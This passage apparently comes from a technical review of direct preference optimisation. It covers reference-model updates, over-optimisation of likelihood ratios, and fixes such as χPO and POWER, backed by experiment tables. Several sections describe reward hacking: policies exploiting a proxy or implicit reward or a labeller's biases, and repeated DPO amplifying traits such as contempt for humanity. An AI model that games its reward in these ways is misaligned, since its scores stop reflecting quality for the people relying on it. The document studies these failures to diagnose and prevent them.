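Both terms contain σ(−m), the pair's weight, which shrinks as training proceeds, so the loss surface flattens. The paper hypothesizes that if the chosen response has become less probable by the time the surface flattens, further training can hardly restore its probability. A hard update of the reference model restores the curvature.

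This may explain why a model fails to recover under a fixed reference, but not why it would recover under a new one. The update also restores the gradient, which still points from the rejected response towards the chosen one. If shared representations made such steps lower the chosen response's probability before the update, they can still do so afterwards. The argument also fits poorly with the IPO results. Part of IPO's curvature keeps its full strength however close a pair is to its target, yet IPO gained more than DPO from updating in the paper's Llama 3 experiments.

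A toy problem gave the hypothesis some support. A tiny recurrent network chose among nine sequences of actions. It first learned to imitate three of them, then trained for 200 epochs on one preference pair made from two of those three. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. With hard or soft updates, those seven lost probability and the chosen sequence gained. However, one of the seven was the third imitated sequence, so part of the drop may have come from a sequence the network had been trained to produce.

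### Gains on summaries and dialogues

The main experiments trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to hold helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4 compared 500 answers from each model with answers from a model trained with ordinary DPO. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points, with α at 0.6 and τ at 512.

| Task | Model size | Soft updates | Hard updates |
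|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2.8B | +4.6 | +5.4 |
| Summaries | 6.9B | −7.8 | +8.4 |
| Summaries | 12B | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| Dialogues | 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 |
| Dialogues | 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 |
| Dialogues | 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 8.4 points is the best of its six results on summaries. With 500 comparisons, the standard error is about 4 points, so the gain is only about two standard errors from zero. One pass over the 73,396 pairs, at 128 per batch, takes about 573 steps, so the reference model changed only once, at step 512, with about 60 steps left. By then the learning rate had fallen below a seventh of its peak. A single late update seems unlikely to explain a large gain, and chance may have contributed.

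The evidence from Llama-3-8B is stronger. After training on UltraFeedback, the model's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.7 with hard updates and 27.3 with soft ones, against 18.2 for DPO. The paper's 9.5-point gain is the difference between hard updates and DPO. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 20.2 with hard updates and 21.3 with soft ones, against 15.9 for DPO. The DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, not from a run alongside the others, but they still seem a fair baseline because Trust Region DPO scored close to them when the updates were weak or rare.

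Gains were smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama 3, which was trained on pairs of its own answers. It scored 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with hard ones, compared with 40.3 for DPO. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the base model averaged 71.2 with DPO, 71.1 with soft updates and 71.3 with hard ones. Updating the reference model evidently improved the chat answers that GPT-4 judged, but it barely changed these test scores.

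### How often to update

The best update rate differed greatly between the two models. For Pythia-2.8B on dialogues, the table again gives wins minus losses against DPO.

| Steps between hard updates | Pythia-2.8B, dialogues | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 26.4 |
| 32 | – | 27.7 |
| 64 | −21.4 | 24.3 |
| 128 | −0.2 | 21.7 |
| 256 | +6.0 | 20.3 |
| 512 | +7.6 | – |
| 1,024 | +8.2 | – |
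| No updates | 0 | 18.2 |

Pythia did best with one or two reference updates in a run of about 1,256 steps, and Llama did best with 14 in about 478. Updating Llama's reference more often than every 16 steps made training and generation unstable, as did soft updates with α at 0.9. This fits the analysis in the previous section, where copying the policy after every step removes DPO's fading weight. The figures are noisy, since Pythia's result for 512 steps is +7.6 here but +3.0 in the main comparison. Still, Llama's scores rise steadily as updates become more frequent, which is better evidence that the reference has an effect than any single comparison.

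The results for soft updates are harder to reconcile with this pattern. With α at 0.2, a reference updated at every step lags the policy by about four steps on average, compared with about seven and a half for a hard update every 16 steps. If closeness to the policy were what mattered, the soft updates should help at least as much as the hard ones, but they scored 16.8 and the hard updates scored 26.4. The soft updates may have run less often in practice than the formula implies, which could explain the difference.

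### Quality at the same distance from the original model

Updating the reference model might simply have the same effect as lowering β, since both let the policy move further. To test this, the study trained Pythia-2.8B on dialogues with several values of β and measured each policy's KL divergence from the original SFT model. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts on qualities such as coherence, correctness and helpfulness.

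At small divergences, the methods scored about the same. As the divergence grew, DPO's answers began to get worse, while the models with updated references reached a higher peak quality and declined later. Updating the reference weakened the constraint keeping the model close to the original, as the theory predicts, but in this experiment the extra divergence was useful.

The study also compared log-probabilities at equal divergence, using a β of 0.03 with updates and 0.01 without. Both chosen and rejected responses kept more probability with updates. This suggests that less probability had moved to text outside the data, though nobody can check this by adding up the probabilities of all that text. With updates, answers were also generally shorter than DPO's at the same divergence, except those from the model with soft updates and a β of 0.01, which repeated words.

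The Pythia runs isolate the effect of the reference model better than any other evidence for updating it. They used the same data, starting model and loss, and differed only in the reference.

### A reference that degrades with the policy

The clearest failure comes from image generators. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) adapted the hard update to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. Its version of DPO compares denoising errors instead of text probabilities. An image's implicit reward is the reference's denoising error on it minus the policy's.

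As with text, the margin can grow even when the policy gets worse on both images in a pair. If the reference has an error of 0.10 on both images, and training raises the policy's error to 0.12 on the chosen image and 0.20 on the rejected one, the margin grows by 0.08 before scaling. Copying this policy into the reference makes its larger errors the new baseline.

Kang and colleagues ran a comparison that changed only the reference model. When they updated it every 32 steps, the trained model could no longer produce plausible images. They hypothesize that frequent updates speed up the drift from the pretrained model until the reference is too damaged to restrain the policy.

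They considered adding another penalty to keep the policy close to the pretrained model, but worried that this would limit exploration, so they instead limit how far the reference can move from the pretrained model. During training, they estimate the divergence between these two models by comparing their denoising errors on a few preferred images. Once the estimate passes a threshold, they freeze the reference, but the policy can still move away from it.

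Automatic scorers compared the complete method's images with those from Stable Diffusion 1.5. On one set of prompts, the method's average win rate was 78.8 per cent, against 69.4 per cent for ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The method also changes how training weights the denoising steps, so this result does not show how much of the gain came from the limit on the reference.

### Longer answers in iterative DPO

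Iterative DPO usually replaces the training data along with the reference model. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang et al., 2024) describes a pipeline in which the current model writes new instructions and candidate answers, and a small reward model called PairRM ranks the answers. The trained model then becomes the reference for the next round.

Shen and colleagues split a fixed number of preference pairs into different numbers of training rounds. Using more rounds gave higher peak scores and steadier training, but also much longer answers. Because each round changed both the reference model and the data, the comparison does not show which change lengthened the answers.

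After a single round of DPO on UltraFeedback's stored answers, Mistral-7B's responses on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,623 characters. After a single round on the model's own answers to the same prompts, with the same ranker, they averaged 2,198. The new data therefore lengthened responses by about 35 per cent before any update to the reference model. Further rounds could compound this length bias.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the model's own answers are too alike. The average gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities was 2.6 nats for the model's own pairs, compared with 99.6 for the stored pairs. A ranker has little basis for telling such similar answers apart, but DPO still has to raise the probability of one relative to the other.

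The new loss multiplies the reference's gap by 1 + α, where α is a positive coefficient unrelated to the α in soft updates. This gives more weight to pairs on which the reference agrees with the ranker. The loss also includes a likelihood term on the chosen answer. Long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities, so the extra weight often favours pairs with a shorter chosen answer and works partly as a length penalty. In iterative training, the new loss achieved competitive scores with much shorter answers than SimPO.

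### Errors carried between rounds

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, examined the effect of wrong preference labels. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on dialogues about helpfulness. After each round, the policy wrote new answers, a reward model picked the better ones, and Fu and Xue randomly swapped a fixed share of the labels. Instead of using the latest policy as the reference, as is usual, their method uses a weighted average of the parameters of the latest and earlier policies. It learns the averaging weights from preference data, with a bonus for spreading them over several models.

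The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred each model's answers to those of the SFT model. Both methods share the first round.

| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Latest policy, round 2 | Latest policy, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
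| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

Without swapped labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in each of three rounds, so updating the reference did not by itself cause a decline over that period. With 10 or 30 per cent of labels swapped, performance peaked in the second round and then fell. The decline at 70 per cent is less informative because most labels then favour the worse answer, and a model that learns from them would be expected to get worse.

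Fu and Xue attribute the late decline to errors that pass from one reference to the next. That is plausible, but each round also introduces newly corrupted labels. A run that kept the SFT model as its reference for all three rounds would help separate the two possible causes.

The second round compares the two kinds of reference more cleanly, because the same first-round policy generates the new answers for both. The merged reference was ahead by 4.1 points without swapped labels and by 1.4 with 10 per cent swapped, so its advantage cannot come only from filtering out label errors. By the third round, the policies have diverged and generate different training data, so the larger differences there no longer isolate the effect of the reference.

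### When repeated DPO amplifies a trait

A model can also become more extreme when no judge checks its answers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait and then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. Their DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four traits: superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), contempt for humanity, and harmful advice.

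The first cycle used 100 pairs. The chosen answers displayed the trait, and the rejected answers came from the initial model. In each later cycle, the previous cycle's model wrote the chosen answers and the initial model wrote the rejected ones. Nobody compared the answers' quality, so the set-up represents users who always prefer the newer model's style. Each cycle continued from the previous model's weights and used that model as its reference. GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 12 prompts for the trait and for coherence, on a scale from 1 to 100.

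The bliss trait grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately, and harmful advice hardly at all. The lucky trait grew under most settings with at least 80 pairs per cycle and became extreme in some runs. Growth was also reliable when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of the initial model.

Coherence scores mostly stayed high, though in a representative run the sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. Only three lucky runs with many pairs and a small β lost coherence. Roe and colleagues also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It rose as the trait grew and fell sharply only in the three incoherent runs. A model can therefore drift a long way without the entropy collapse the theory predicts.

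Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly stopped the growth. Even a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle produced only a slight rise, which ended after the second cycle. But restarting changes both the starting weights and the reference, since both then come from the initial model.

A rough calculation can separate them. The formula by Pan and colleagues, given earlier for chosen and rejected responses from two different sources, predicts each cycle's optimum. Let D be the increase in the log-odds of the trait over the initial model. The optimum is D · (1 + 1/β) if the previous model is the reference, and D/β if the initial model is. Suppose β is 0.1 and each cycle covers only 5 per cent of the distance from its starting weights to the optimum.

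| Starting weights | Reference | Change in D per cycle | D after four cycles, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | Previous model | × 1.50 | 5.06 |
| Previous model | Initial model | × 1.45 | 4.42 |
| Initial model | Initial model | × 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Initial model | Previous model | × 0.55 | 0.09 |

Roe and colleagues tested the combinations in the first and third rows. In this calculation, nearly all of the difference comes from the starting weights. The calculation probably understates the reference's role, because a fixed reference also lowers the weight on pairs the policy has already learned. Still, the experiment is weak evidence against reference updates in particular.

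No trait clearly grew when the same model trained repeatedly, without restarts, to imitate documents it had written, so carrying the weights forward was not enough on its own to amplify traits. Under imitation, traits usually persisted or faded. Of 270 runs on documents with restarts, only 12 met the study's definition of amplification, a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later. Imitation trains a model to reproduce the previous one, whereas DPO pushes the policy further in the direction that separates the previous model from the initial one.

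### Iterated training with a reward model

Iterated RLHF is a useful comparison because it trains an explicit reward model in every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a much larger "gold" reward model labelled the answers in place of human raters. Reinforcement learning then optimised the policy against a small reward model trained on these labels.

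Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, because the reward models matched the gold model's preferences more closely. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the combined data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

Wolf and colleagues also varied the policy's starting weights. Restarting from the SFT model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a log-ratio of 100 nats reduced the reward by just 0.01 points. The choice of reference can hardly have mattered much, which again suggests that the starting weights explain the results.

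The benefit of keeping old data may not carry over to DPO. A reward model can learn from old answers without directly changing the policy's probabilities, whereas DPO would keep lowering the probability of old rejected answers that the current policy rarely writes, which makes squeezing more likely.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Experiment | Preference data | Source of the labels | Isolates the reference? | Result of updating |
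|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Region DPO, Pythia | Reused | Human raters | Yes | Mixed, mostly gains |
| Trust Region DPO, Llama 3 base | Reused | GPT-4 | Mostly, with a borrowed baseline | Gains in chat quality |
| Diffusion models | Reused | Human raters | Yes | Degenerate images |
| AIPO's rounds | New each round | Reward model | No | Higher scores, longer answers |
| TPMM-DPO's rounds | New each round | Reward model, some labels swapped | Only merged against latest, in round 2 | Gains with clean labels, late decline with noise |
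| Repeated DPO on a trait | New each cycle | None, newer model always preferred | No | Growth in most traits |

Trust Region DPO improved models on reused pairs, while freshly written pairs amplified the traits, so the freshness of the data does not explain the split in results. The source of the labels fits the iterative experiments better. New answers helped when an outside judge could usually tell which was better, helped less when many labels were wrong, and reinforced the model's own habits when no one judged them. Using an outside judge did not prevent every problem, since answers still grew longer under PairRM.

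Within a single run on fixed data, the best-supported explanation for failure is how often the reference model is updated. For Pythia-2.8B, changing only the interval between updates turned a small gain into a 21-point drop. No interval suits every model, since updating every 32 steps worked best for Llama 3 but ruined the image generator.

Keeping the reference tied to earlier models also seems to help. Kang and colleagues limit how far the reference can drift, while Fu and Xue's merged reference retains part of the earlier policies. Only Fu and Xue's second-round comparison tests this separately from other changes. The most useful missing experiment would test all four combinations of starting weights and reference from the calculation above, with both clean and noisy labels.

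### Software settings and logging

Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, includes Trust Region DPO as an option in its DPO trainer. In releases from 2025, `sync_ref_model` turns on updates to the reference model and is off by default. `ref_model_sync_steps` sets the number of steps between updates (512 by default), and `ref_model_mixup_alpha` sets the policy's share in each update (0.6 by default). A share of 1 gives a hard update, and an interval of one step gives a soft update at every step. The defaults combine the two in a partial update every 512 steps, so a run of 478 steps, like the Llama 3 runs above, would finish without updating the reference model.

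In the Trust Region experiments, updating the reference model added only 3 to 4 per cent to DPO's training time, though the reference has to stay in memory.

The trainer's usual logs report implicit rewards relative to the current reference, so they leave out any drop in log-probability that occurred before the last reference update. To track the total change in log-probability for chosen and rejected responses, developers can set aside some preference pairs, compute the original model's log-probabilities for them once, and subtract these from the policy's.

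Developers also need fresh samples, because stored pairs don't show what the policy now writes instead. Averaging log(policy/original) over the policy's samples estimates how far the policy has moved into text that the original model would rarely write. Averaging log(original/policy) over the original model's samples shows whether the policy has stopped giving answers it used to give.

Response length and sentence length are easy to record and would have revealed problems in two of these studies. In iterative DPO, answers grew longer while benchmark scores rose. In the trait experiments, sentences got shorter while coherence scores stayed fairly high. Entropy is also worth recording, but an increase doesn't prove that training is going well, since entropy rose along with the lucky trait. A judge that did not label the training pairs is better for assessing quality, because the policy may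 have learned to exploit the labeller's biases.

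## Over-optimising a likelihood ratio

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps improving its objective after the output's true quality has begun to fall. Researchers usually look for it by plotting quality against the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Quality first rises with divergence and then falls, as it did for the Pythia models in the Trust Region DPO experiments.

### A policy that scores itself

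An overfitted model does worse on new examples from the same source as its training data, so a held-out set exposes the problem. Over-optimisation in classic RLHF instead occurs when the policy finds responses that a separate reward model overrates, often because they are unlike the reward model's training data.

Researchers disagree about how to classify DPO's failures. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats them as overfitting, because DPO has no separate reward model to score responses that the policy finds by exploring. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that over-optimisation is distinct from overfitting. The policy can generate responses that are missing from the dataset, and the dataset cannot show how good those responses are.

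The implicit reward supports the second view. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, describes DPO as fitting a reward model whose best policy has an exact formula. Conversely, any policy π can supply the reward for the RLHF objective. If p is the policy to be chosen, the objective becomes

average over p of β · log(π/ref) − β · KL(p ‖ ref) = −β · KL(p ‖ π)

The maximum is zero, reached when p equals π, so every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. This result appears in both *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) and the work of Huang and colleagues. Only the raters' comparisons connect the implicit reward to quality.

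In the three-response example, the broken policy's implicit rewards are −0.39 for the chosen response, −1.31 for the rejected one and 0.46 for the gibberish. The gibberish has the highest reward even though no rater has compared it with anything. Held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pair would not reveal this, because the policy would still rank them correctly.

### Quality against distance from the reference

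The best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, in which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose hinge loss reaches zero at a fixed margin) at seven values of β each. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

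Runs with all three losses peaked and then declined. When the constraint to stay close to the reference model was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. No pair had been repeated by then, so repeated training on the same pairs cannot explain the decline.

The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and declined almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the reference, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This is consistent with IPO's finite target for the gap between the two log-ratios.

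Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that earlier work had used for RLHF:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ ref)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the curve rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

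Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate under DPO or SLiC. IPO showed a weak relationship between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the lowest loss could easily pick one well past the peak in win rate.

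Length explains part of the problem. On new samples, length accounted for more of the variation in implicit reward when the model was small or had stayed close to the reference. However, adding a length penalty to the loss did not remove the hump.

The same study gives a reason to expect chosen responses to lose probability. If supervised fine-tuning has already matched the reference to the chosen responses, their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(ref ‖ π), which becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. Quality also rose and then fell with increasing divergence, so a moderate drop in the chosen responses' probability accompanied improvement, while a larger drop accompanied decline.

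The same early peak appeared in later experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries and judged the results with a "gold" reward model. At a β of 0.01, DPO and several repaired versions peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data. Huang and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, on which DPO peaked about halfway through the first pass.

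The height of the peak depends on the method. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its method, ε-DPO, reaches a higher peak than DPO and a better trade-off between quality and divergence than Trust Region DPO. Much of the evidence about when the peak occurs comes from small models that summarise Reddit posts, so the early peak may not appear with larger models or broader data.

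### When a more likely answer is no better

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined the likelihoods themselves. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and a private dataset. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

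The best models did not assign the highest likelihood to the chosen responses, nor did they have the widest likelihood gap between chosen and rejected ones. A curve with a peak fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood and quality about 25 per cent better than a straight line. DPO and IPO runs with very large gaps often got worse after 1,000 steps.

Shi and colleagues attribute the early improvement to diversity. When the chosen response becomes slightly less likely, other wordings become more likely, and some of them suit new prompts better. Runs with lower likelihoods produced more varied text across prompts. But likelihood, diversity and quality all change together during training, so this correlation doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement.

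Some fixes add a likelihood term to the loss to keep the chosen responses likely. With DPO, this term had little effect on quality when it barely changed the likelihood of those responses, and raising their likelihood too far could lower quality. Keeping chosen responses likely is therefore a poor goal in itself.

One of the two signs of excessive diversity that Shi and colleagues propose is a fall in entropy over the ten most likely next tokens. Suppose only three tokens matter, and the one from the chosen response starts with probability 0.80 while the others have 0.10 each, giving an entropy of 0.92 bits. As the chosen token loses probability, all three approach one third and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. If one of the other tokens then rises to 0.80, leaving 0.10 for each of the remaining two, the entropy falls back to 0.92 bits.

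In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often started to fall at about the same time as quality. The paper suggests stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but no threshold can separate the start of this example from its end. The change from rising to falling entropy is the more useful signal, and the paper also describes it as particularly strong.

The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. It appeared with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising while quality declined. This study's hinge loss compares the policy's own likelihoods and uses the reference only in an added term that supports the chosen response. As the distribution flattens, the model can pick odd tokens and even switch languages mid-answer.

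How much harm this does depends on how the model samples. Shi and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 75 per cent of the probability. This excludes every token outside the top ten whenever the top ten hold at least 75 per cent.

Both signs can miss a change in content, such as the traits that repeated DPO amplified, mostly without a drop in entropy.

### The coverage argument

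A general argument connects these results:

1. A likelihood ratio is informative about quality only for responses similar to those that raters have compared.
2. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the comparisons do not cover.
3. The score therefore becomes less informative as it rises.

Huang and colleagues make the first premise exact for pairs that the reference model wrote. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the implicit reward's differences on such pairs. When the policy writes one of the two responses instead, the average error is at most

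√C · ε, where C = average over the policy's responses of π(y|x)/ref(y|x)

The coverage coefficient C is 1 if the policy equals the reference. In the three-response example, C is 1.9 for the sensible policy and 98 for the broken one. The error on the sensible policy's output can therefore be at most 1.4 times the error on the reference's output, while the error on the broken policy's output can be up to almost ten times as large.

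The reference model matters here as the source of the preference pairs. If other models wrote the pairs, a policy can stay close to the reference and still write text that the comparisons do not cover. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that training can go wrong even when the policy diverges little from its starting model.

For the second premise, Nguyen and colleagues explain why DPO does little to stop the policy from drifting. If h is the gap between the two log-ratios, the loss near the start of training is approximately

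0.693 − (β/2) · h + (β²/8) · h²

The term in h widens the gap, and the term in h² limits the widening. The h² term's average gradient matches that of a KL penalty, up to a constant factor, when the current policy generates both responses, but not when the pairs are stored. In the worked pair, the h² term lowers the chosen response's probability further, as IPO does. In a small example with four responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the h² term and a true KL penalty agreed at large β but could point in opposite directions at small β.

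This conclusion is too strong, because √C · ε is only an upper limit. A network that generalises well may score unfamiliar responses correctly, and the rising half of the hump shows that some movement away from the reference helps. The argument shows how the score can become unreliable, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

### Fresh samples and checkable answers

If poor coverage causes the decline, judging fresh samples from the current policy should reduce it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that online and offline methods both over-optimise, but that online methods lose less quality at the same divergence. This supports the argument, but Tang and colleagues also found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference.

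Fresh samples may help by extending the comparisons to the policy's current outputs and by turning DPO's regularisation into a real KL penalty. Neither effect corrects a biased judge, so answers can still grow longer, as they did in iterative DPO with PairRM.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to get the second benefit from stored pairs by weighting each pair's loss by

[π(y⁺|x)/ref(y⁺|x)] · [π(y⁻|x)/ref(y⁻|x)]

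with an upper limit on the weight. (The paper's formula has a maximum where the description requires a minimum.) In the worked pair, the weight is e^(−23), or about one in ten billion, so the pair practically drops out. The method works largely as automatic early stopping, as the paper itself observes. At a β of 0.01 it avoided the decline on Reddit summaries. On dialogues it won 74.0 per cent of comparisons with the dataset's chosen answers, against 71.1 for DPO.

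A program that checks the answer to a sum is as reliable on unfamiliar responses as on familiar ones. Reinforcement learning that checks every new sample can therefore keep its reward accurate however much the policy changes, though the policy's responses may still become less varied. DPO on stored pairs benefits much less from such a checker, because accurate labels on old responses don't show whether new responses are correct.

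Shi and colleagues found that models that assigned a higher likelihood to the chosen responses answered more questions correctly on two trivia tests. This apparent exception to likelihood over-optimisation may arise because DPO usually lowers that likelihood as training proceeds, so the models with the highest likelihood may be the ones that had changed least and forgotten least. Shi and colleagues attributed the result to better memorisation, but the chosen responses were not answers to the trivia questions.

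Tests with checkable answers can also reveal damage that a chat benchmark misses. In all four set-ups tested by Rashidinejad and Tian, SimPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered GSM8K accuracy, by between 1.0 and 13.7 points. DPO's effect on GSM8K ranged from −4.6 to +5.5 points. A loss of maths skill is not over-optimisation if the preference data measured only chat quality, but a developer who wants both would still count it as harm.

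### A heavier penalty for leaving the reference

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, adds the coverage coefficient C to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The penalty then grows with the same quantity that limits the reward's error. After a derivation parallel to DPO's, the only essential change to the loss is to replace each log-ratio log z with

z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/ref(y|x)

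If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as the reference model does. Adding the chi-squared term lowers that limit to roughly 11 times.

An example from the paper shows why this matters. Four responses have the true rewards below, but the data happen to contain neither of the two rare ones. Two reward functions fit the data equally well, and training picks the wrong one. With β at 0.1, the best policies for the wrong reward are:

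| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | KL only | With chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | under 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

With the KL penalty alone, the policy puts nearly all its probability on a response for which there is no evidence. With the heavier penalty, it still performs better than the reference model. Rashidinejad and Tian object that the example changes the probabilities of responses that were not used in training, which gradient descent would not do if each response had its own parameters. This objection is weaker for language models, because their responses share parameters.

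The new term also multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by 1 + z, which starts at 2 for both responses. As the rejected response becomes rare, its factor falls to 1, while the chosen response's factor stays near 2 if its probability doesn't fall much. The rejected response's gradient therefore weakens relative to the chosen response's, much as in DPO-Shift. But if both probabilities have already collapsed, both factors are close to 1 and the loss behaves like DPO's.

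For that reason, the χPO loss does not exclude the broken policy in the three-response example. That policy's loss is 0.335 under χPO and 0.336 under DPO. The theorem excludes the policy by assuming that implicit rewards stay within a limited range for all responses. Under χPO, the gibberish would have an implicit reward of 10.4, far outside any reasonable range. Clipping the margin on stored pairs during training does not enforce the limit on unseen text.

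Huang and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

At the usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings, although it also lost 8 points between the second and fourth passes at the larger β. Part of its advantage at equal β comes from a stronger penalty, because χPO adds a second penalty to the one in DPO. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, χPO was the only earlier fix that avoided the decline at a β of 0.01.

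*SquareχPO* (2025) adapts the idea to private and corrupted preference labels. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies a chi-squared penalty when a trained model generates answers, without further training.

### Lucky wins and unlucky losses

Rashidinejad and Tian describe two types of reward hacking that involve responses that appear only rarely in the data. In Type I, a poor response wins its few comparisons by luck, and training raises its probability. In Type II, a good response loses by luck, and training lowers its probability, even if the starting model already favoured it.

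The worse response often wins a comparison by luck. If two rewards differ by 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a 27 per cent chance of winning. The paper constructs cases with three responses in which DPO, IPO and SimPO fall short of the best policy by a fixed amount with a probability of at least 10 per cent, however large the dataset. The rare response becomes rarer as the dataset grows, so a single comparison can still determine whether the trained policy favours it. χPO also fails when β is at most one third. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, which assumes that the reference model generated the pairs.

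Their remedy for Type I is POWER, which trains the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the data. In its practical form the loss is

−log σ(β · [ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻ + 1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻|]) − η · β · ℓ⁺

where ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token, |y| is its length in tokens and η sets the strength of the last term. For responses of 100 and 200 tokens, the two length terms add only 0.005, so POWER closely resembles SimPO with a likelihood term. That term counts how often raters chose a response. One lucky win among a thousand comparisons contributes a thousandth of the pull, and a small η is enough to solve the Type I example.

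POWER alone doesn't prevent Type II, so the full method, POWER-DL, lets the preference labels change during training. Each label starts at 1 and moves gradually towards the value at which the pair's gradient is zero. For a response that won its only comparison, that value is the probability with which the policy currently prefers it. If that probability is 0.2, the label moves from 1 towards 0.2 and the pair stops influencing training. On frequently compared pairs, the policy learns the raters' preference before the label has moved far.

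The proof treats each response as a separate option and measures coverage by how often the same pair recurs. The theorem does not cover language data, where almost every pair occurs once and the method has to rely on similar pairs that move the shared parameters in the same direction.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B models and pairs from two sources. These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

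| Prompts | Who wrote the pairs | DPO | χPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Other models | 18.52 | 11.06 | 25.35 | 29.57 | 31.52 |
| UltraFeedback | Other models | 22.53 | 13.16 | 24.38 | 23.72 | 27.00 |
| HelpSteer2 | The starting model | 40.87 | 42.10 | 43.23 | 43.52 | 47.16 |
| UltraFeedback | The starting model | 44.20 | 44.25 | 43.24 | 46.93 | 48.97 |

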